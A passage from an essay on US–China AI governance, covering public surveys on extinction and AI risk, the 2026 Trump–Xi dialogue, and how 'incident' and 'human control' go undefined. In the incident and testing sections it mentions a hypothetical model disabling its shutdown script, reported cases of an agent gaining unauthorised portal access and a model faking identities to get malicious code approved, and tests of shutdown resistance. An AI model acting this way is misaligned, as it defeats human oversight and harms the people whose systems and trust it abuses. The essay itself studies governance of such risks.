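American companies also make their models refuse some requests, such as those for a pathogen recipe, so users' control is limited in both countries. The countries differ in who sets those limits and how people can challenge them. An American user can criticise a company's policy, choose another model or campaign for a different law. A Chinese user can switch only to another approved model, which must meet the same political requirements, and campaigning against those requirements may itself be treated as a political security issue.

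According to state television's account of version 3.0, carried by 央广网, the government writes the rules and monitors risks, companies build safety into every stage of a product's life, and industry groups and the public help to supervise. If a model began copying itself across the internet, the company, the government and most users would want to stop it. But they might disagree if the company wanted to shut down a model that the army was using, or if the Party ordered the company to keep running a system that its engineers thought unsafe.

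## Surveys and experiments on what people count as a catastrophe

Regulators' documents don't show how many people share the values in them, but psychologists have asked members of the public whether human extinction would be bad. Most people think it would, though by a smaller majority than one might expect, and few think it would be much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors.

### Everyone dead compared with most people dead

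Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison of near-extinction and extinction into an experiment. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In Parfit's version, 99 percent die, but they chose 80 percent to make recovery more plausible.

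Of the 257 people who saw this plain version, 83 percent ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. The researchers then asked those who gave this ranking which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Only 23 percent chose the second difference, as Parfit did.

This affects how governments should spend money. The earlier choice was between removing a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and removing a 2 percent chance of a disaster that kills 80 percent. If the smaller disaster has a badness of 1, anyone who finds the first difference greater must rate extinction below 2. For them, removing the 1 percent chance of extinction prevents less than 0.02 units of expected badness, while removing the 2 percent chance of the smaller disaster prevents 0.02. If people multiply badness by probability, the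 77 percent should therefore prefer to prevent the smaller disaster, and the 23 percent should prefer to prevent extinction.

Other participants saw altered versions. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found the step to 100 percent worse. The full samples had 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
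| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues think people given the plain version focus on the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 percent already includes most of the victims of extinction. In the zebra and sterilisation versions, they think people feel less for the individuals and pay more attention to the end of the species. In the American sample, the difference between the sterilisation and plain versions was not statistically significant.

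They also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the plain version, 86 percent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This is better evidence than Cremer and Kemp had for their claim that the field's values are unrepresentative. But the gap between these people and the British public shrinks from 62 points to 18 when both groups read about the wonderful future. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what people expect, or happen to think of, rather than what they value.

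The wonderful future had no war, crime or sadness, which nobody can guarantee. That version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it changed more than one thing. In a Future of Life Institute article with the same title as the study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert suggested that lay views on extinction may be unstable and shift with small changes in framing. If so, neither 23 nor 77 percent can be treated as a settled measure of British opinion.

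### American and Chinese judgments of extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked American and Chinese participants whether human extinction would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
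| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Fewer than one in ten people in each sample called extinction good, which is the closest these surveys come to unanimity. But roughly a fifth to a quarter called it neither good nor bad. Most of the Americans asked about their assumptions had pictured a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everyone, rather than a peaceful decline.

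Some people who called extinction neutral may not hold that view firmly. In the 2024 sample, 66 percent called extinction bad, but 74 percent then rated it above the midpoint of a seven-point scale of badness. At least 7 percent must therefore have called it neutral or good and then rated it fairly bad. When Schubert and colleagues gave 183 Americans no neutral option, 78 percent chose "bad".

On this evidence, people within each country disagree about whether extinction is bad, but the samples are too small to show that the two countries agree. Sampling error alone could hide a gap of about ten points between the 2022 American sample and the Chinese one. The Chinese participants also came from an online panel, which probably includes few elderly villagers. Their average age was 35, and the sample excludes 59 of the 202 recruits, who failed an attention check.

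American online samples have problems too. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research finding that participants from Prolific, the website that supplied Coleman's American samples, may give a misleading picture of some attitudes to AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that some of the 300 people it surveyed through Prolific did not take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves.

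People divide more sharply over how high a priority preventing extinction should be. In the 2022 American sample, 63 percent agreed that it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The rankings for extinction also varied more than those for any other issue, and more than random rankings would have, which means many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

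Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, well above the median estimates of its likelihood, 5 and 15 percent. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. Their median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among the other participants. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. Apparently, even if citizens agree that extinction is bad and that the risk is high enough to come first, a government can't infer from this what they would give up to prevent it.

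### What polls about AI ask

These experiments covered extinction from any cause. Pollsters usually ask how likely or worrying an AI disaster is, and they get very different answers depending on the wording. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). By mid-2026 AI was considerably more capable, but only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters then thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

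The samples differ, but the wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone can believe that AI will "destroy humanity" by ruining friendship and honest work without expecting anyone to die. A question about concern is even easier to say yes to. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but someone who puts the chance at 2 percent could reasonably be concerned. Respondents worried more about people using AI to harm others.

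Fewer people mention such dangers unprompted. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 Americans in their own words. Losing jobs came up 144 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. Extinction was not among the themes that at least ten people raised, though some who wrote about uncontrollable AI may have had it in mind. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) points out that asking people to recall risks and asking them to rate a list measure different things. A rating can show that people accept "extinction" as a catastrophe once a pollster suggests it, but not that they would include it in their own definition.

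Fear of losing control is widespread too. In the YouGov poll, 63 percent thought AI likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The research company Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and found loss of human control among the most common concerns, according to GZERO Media (2026). But questions about control can refer to different things. A nine-country survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), asked whether "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions. A warehouse worker could agree because an app decides her shifts, even if the company can switch the app off. None of these questions is about which humans ought to have control, so the answers don't show how many people would object to a council that rules through an obedient AI.

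In a 2026 Politico poll of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France, people disagreed more within countries than between them about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reports that between 55 and 65 percent of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk, while 22 to 33 percent saw a very low risk or none.

Groups within one country can be further apart. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Translation cannot explain this 30-point gap, although the surveys took place a year apart and the students are an unusual group.

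### Chinese optimism and Chinese fears

The largest differences between countries concern AI in general. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of people in China and 35 percent in the United States said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. An Edelman poll reported in *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) found that 87 percent of Chinese and 32 percent of Americans trusted AI.

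Concern about AI also varies among non-Western countries and within the West. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40 percent of young adults in both the United States and India called the dangers of AI "very serious". The share was slightly lower in Indonesia and South Africa and far lower in China. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a split within the West.

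People can be optimistic about AI and still think that losing control of it would be terrible. Ipsos (2026) reports that across 32 countries, 52 percent of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56 percent were excited, so at least 8 percent must have been both. The choice of question can also reverse the overall result. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, whereas Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found more people concerned than excited across 25 countries.

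Chinese respondents may also differ from Americans in their forecasts rather than their values. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Someone who expects this to work will tell a pollster that loss of control is unlikely, but might still consider it a catastrophe if it happened.

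Students surveyed at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. The Effective Altruism Forum's version of the *Survey* reports that their greatest worry about AI was surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 61 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Elite students don't represent China, but their main worry is very different from the security minister's, which was hostile forces spreading political rumours. A treaty based on the government's list of dangers might not reflect what Chinese citizens fear.

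Other Chinese data need even more caution. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, every Chinese participant who rated the misuse of AI by criminals gave it the maximum risk score, which suggests that very few people rated it. Public debate is also less open in China. The New York Times, quoted by New Savanna (2026), reported that officials may be silencing people who are pessimistic about AI, and that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes. People who rarely see such warnings may be sincerely more confident, and others may keep their doubts to themselves. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* adds that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, fear and optimism can look the same from outside.

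Translation can also make answers hard to compare. If a Chinese questionnaire asks whether AI is *anquan*, which can mean safe or secure, one respondent may think of stolen data, another of fraud and a third of social unrest, while an American who reads "safe" may think of a car crash. The two countries' answers could then differ entirely because of the word. The elite students' survey used many questions translated from Western surveys so that the results could be compared directly, but a reader in the *Survey* discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, still wondered how comparable they were. Coleman and colleagues had an easier task because "human extinction" describes an event and doesn't require a choice between safety and security. They used a professional translation, which a native speaker checked.

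### Animals, digital minds and successors

People apply different standards to humans and other animals. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies in which 472 participants thought torturing an animal was worse than killing it. With human victims, the difference shrank or reversed. This was partly because people attribute different kinds of mind to humans and animals, and partly because they object more to the loss of a human life whatever the victim's mind is like. A person may therefore measure a human catastrophe in deaths and an animal catastrophe in pain. However, participants judged individual victims, so the studies don't show how many suffering hens would be as bad as a human disaster.

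Attitudes to digital minds are harder to classify. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports surveys of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023, in which 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69 percent supported banning sentient AI, and 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans. The first two figures total 107 percent, so at least 7 percent supported both the ban and legal rights. These positions are consistent, since someone can oppose creating beings that might suffer and still want to protect any that exist. Others may want the ban to protect themselves. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, AI gaining consciousness appears 19 times among the fears. The elite Chinese students ranked the suffering of artificial entities last among their worries.

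The disagreement could become more important if digital minds ever exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert forecast was that 60 percent of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created. If that forecast is right, most citizens would think a treaty protecting "sentient life" covered some computers, but a large minority would disagree.

Chin and colleagues write that the idea of letting AI succeed humanity has gradually gained momentum, and mention a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead. But no one seems to have asked a representative sample in any country whether they would accept AI successors. Support for banning sentient AI suggests that most Americans would refuse, but opposing the creation of such systems is different from judging a world in which they flourish after people have gone. Researchers could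 test this by adding to Schubert's three outcomes a fourth in which people stop having children and conscious AI systems go on to live well. The answers would show how many people count the end of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe even when nobody is killed and conscious beings remain to enjoy the future.

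## What governments have signed and what they left undefined

Officials negotiate treaties and later decide what the words cover, so the texts they publish are a practical test of whether governments with opposed values can agree on what to avoid. The most important recent case is the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, where the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI.

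### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments issued separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI, not a joint text. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI appears in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

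| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry (English version) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
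| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that diplomats almost certainly agreed on the wording and then let each side use its own name for the technology. The difference between "by" and "in" November is probably trivial.

The name for artificial intelligence is a small example of one government announcing an agreement that the other doesn't confirm. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). They would not need to seek consensus if they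 had already agreed on the term.

Trump likes the new name because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He uses the name for all AI, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American lawyer could therefore argue that an "SI incident" must involve such a system, while a Chinese lawyer could argue that an "AI incident" could involve any chatbot.

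Neither passage contains the words "catastrophe", "control" or "safety", though CBS News added "safety" in its headline. The Chinese original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the United States Reach Eight Points of Consensus"), doesn't use *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, in the passage either. This wording avoids the question of whether the talks are about safety or security, but it also omits any description of what the two countries want to prevent.

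Both governments describe their relationship as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but only China has defined "respect". Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system and its core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). If an American chatbot urged Chinese users to demand elections, Chinese officials could say that the United States was failing to show the respect it had promised.

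### What counts as an incident

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet doesn't define "incident". The Chinese text doesn't define its word either. That word, *shijian* (事件), can mean an event of almost any kind, and Chinese officials already apply it to political speech. China's 2017 national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents has a category for "information content" incidents, which covers spreading banned information online, or using the internet to stir up marches, in ways that endanger national security or social stability.

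The United States began with a narrower proposal. On 20 September, four days before the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), *Bessent*, Associated Press). The Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The texts published later referred instead to a "communication channel" and omitted the reference to national security. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on 3 October that the United States still intended to propose a notification mechanism.

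A country with a duty to notify must report certain events even when it would rather not, so both sides need to know which events those are. A communication channel needs no such definition, because each side decides when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for use "in time of emergency", which they left undefined, and their leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

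ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new AI channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison fits the 1963 agreement, but the United States and China have not published anything like the 1971 agreement.

Some imaginary cases show how much this leaves open:

- An American company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a hospital in Wuhan, and the company stops it after two hours. Both governments would probably call this an incident. But the hospital hasn't noticed, and nothing in the published texts obliges an American official to pick up the phone.
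- Students in Chengdu use an American model to write thousands of posts calling for a march. Chinese officials could call this an incident under the categories of their 2017 plan, while American officials would call it free speech.
- A model in a Shenzhen laboratory disables its shutdown script during a test. American officials would want to know, but the company might consider it an ordinary test result and a trade secret.

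The governments could write a narrower definition modelled on the 1971 agreement. For example, they could define an incident as any case in which an AI system is running without permission on computers in the other country and its operator cannot stop it. An investigator could apply this definition without judging anyone's politics, so it does well on sense (d), application. It would not cover the posts in Chengdu, because the company can switch the model off.

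The definition also leaves out a lot that people worry about. ChinaTechNews mentions two real cases that had alarmed the public by the time of the summit. An OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and an Anthropic model had invented fake identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The first happened in a third country and the second wasn't a break-in, so the definition would cover neither. It would also leave out the hospital in Wuhan if the company could have stopped the agent as soon as it noticed. Negotiators could widen the definition, but they would then have to decide whose computers matter, how much deception is too much and how quickly a company must act.

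### Misuse, guardrails and human control

The phrases about what AI must never do come from one side's accounts. According to the Chinese summary of the leaders' talks, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither phrase is in China's own list of eight agreed points or in the American passage on the talks. Guangming Online reported Wang Yi as saying that both leaders had agreed to prevent misuse and abuse, but that is still the Chinese side's account of what Trump accepted.

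Xi's wording also varied. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that at the White House he spoke of ensuring "that development of AI is always under human control". People can control the development of AI by choosing which models companies build and still lose control of a finished model. A government that directs its technology industry could claim to satisfy this wording already.

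Hours before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted this too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). According to the Chinese summary, however, he told Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. Each government therefore described the other's position as close to its own.

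Neither leader's phrase is specific enough to apply. Trump uses "guardrail" to mean American prosecutors, but the word could equally mean a ban on AI-designed pathogens, a limit on chip sales or a telephone hotline. "Human control" doesn't specify which humans should have control.

In war, "human control" could require very little. An officer who has ten minutes to approve 200 targets chosen by an AI system has three seconds for each, yet formally a human controls every decision. Both countries' navies also have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. If switching on such a gun in the morning counts as human control, a rule requiring human control would permit almost anything. If it doesn't count, both countries would already be breaking the rule.

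Xi had accepted a clearer commitment in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That statement doesn't specify which humans either, but it covers a single decision that each country already reserves for its highest leaders. Both governments published it, which shows that they can put a limit on military AI in writing when the limit is narrow enough.

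### Multilateral texts

The Bletchley Declaration is the earlier model for such agreements. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it at the British summit of November 2023. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, but doesn't define "catastrophic". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about disinformation. They accepted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China could treat banned opinions as disinformation and the United States could decline to, without either departing from the declaration.

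When governments tried to be more exact, fewer of them signed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They mentioned models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed a much more general declaration, and the United States and Britain refused. These decisions are weak evidence of disagreement over the wording, since governments refuse to sign for many reasons, including who is hosting. Still, the United States and China have never signed the same definition of a severe risk.

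The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of European laws that protect fundamental rights. China would presumably reject the clause on rights, but the other three make sense without it and could serve as a first draft of a shared definition for the channel between Washington and Beijing.

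Speakers at the UN Security Council also talked about control the day before Trump and Xi met. Roytburg reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and that Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to "retain human judgment and control". Bengio's version is more demanding because someone would have to demonstrate that control. But "our" could refer to humanity, governments or the companies that build the systems.

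| Text | Who accepted it | Main undefined terms | Who would interpret them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | The United States and China, in separate texts | Incidents, risks | Each government |
| Commitment on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control | Each government |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm | Each country, under its own laws |
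| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Ministers at the summit, but not China's | Severe risks | Each country, until they agree on thresholds |

The United States and China also disagree about whether outsiders should interpret anything. Asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI, a Chinese spokesperson said the UN should be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China risks little by supporting a UN role while the United States blocks one, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept a UN inspector in a Chinese laboratory.

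### Useful silence or no agreement

Rival governments may have left their reasons and definitions out of what they signed because they could cooperate without them, as judges do when they agree on a result but not on a theory. Alternatively, they may have had no reasons or definitions to include.

The case for leaving disputed questions unsettled is strongest for the US-China alert channel. The two sides agreed on a common sentence despite the question of what to call the technology. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of their proposal, although China regards those controls as an AI risk. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led AI organisation, had told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If negotiators had insisted on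 settling that argument first, they would still have no channel.

Other statements also suggest that the two governments have not agreed on what the channel is for. In the weeks before the summit, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings as fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. A state-media commentary on the new dialogue, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI Worldwide"), lists the spreading risks as false information, privacy leaks, entrenched algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. It later suggests discussing whether systems are safe and controllable. Only part of that agenda would match the concerns of an American official worried about runaway AI agents.

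The order of the steps also suggests that the governments avoided the hard task of naming what they oppose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had advised the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add verification and finally a global alert system. The United States and China started with the alerts, the only one of those steps that doesn't require them to name anything they oppose.

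Leaving terms undefined seems useful where the governments agreed to do something specific, which is to talk, but it seems to reflect a lack of agreement where each leader used his own phrase, such as "our guardrail" or "human control". This doesn't show that they couldn't agree on a definition, since the 1971 agreement came eight years after the hotline and the AI channel was only about ten weeks old in early December.

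The governments' later conduct could show which explanation is right. Using the channel to complain about the other side's AI would prove little, since a government would have complained anyway, but reporting an embarrassing incident of its own would be much stronger evidence that it really agrees about the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government that really agrees has a 60 percent chance of making such a report within two years, and one that doesn't has a 10 percent chance. An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of real agreement at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent, after a report, and at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent, after two years without one.

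A channel can also fail because the other side doesn't take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart. If an AI agent from one country were loose in the other's power grid, an unanswered call would be strong evidence against a quiet understanding between the two governments.

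A joint test would require more agreement than a phone call would. Engineers from both countries could take a model that anyone can download, so that neither side revealed secrets, and test whether it resists being shut down. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as resisting and how often a model may do it and still pass. If the Chinese team wanted to add questions about Taiwan, or the American team wanted to add questions about Communist Party propaganda, both sides would learn from the argument how much of the subject they could agree on.

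An agreed threshold would be the best evidence. For example, the governments could promise to notify each other within 24 hours whenever an AI system had run on another country's computers for more than an hour and nobody could stop it. They would choose the numbers before knowing which of them the rule would embarrass first. The threshold would also be public, whereas incident reports might be confidential, and outsiders could then wrongly conclude that the reporting channel wasn't working.
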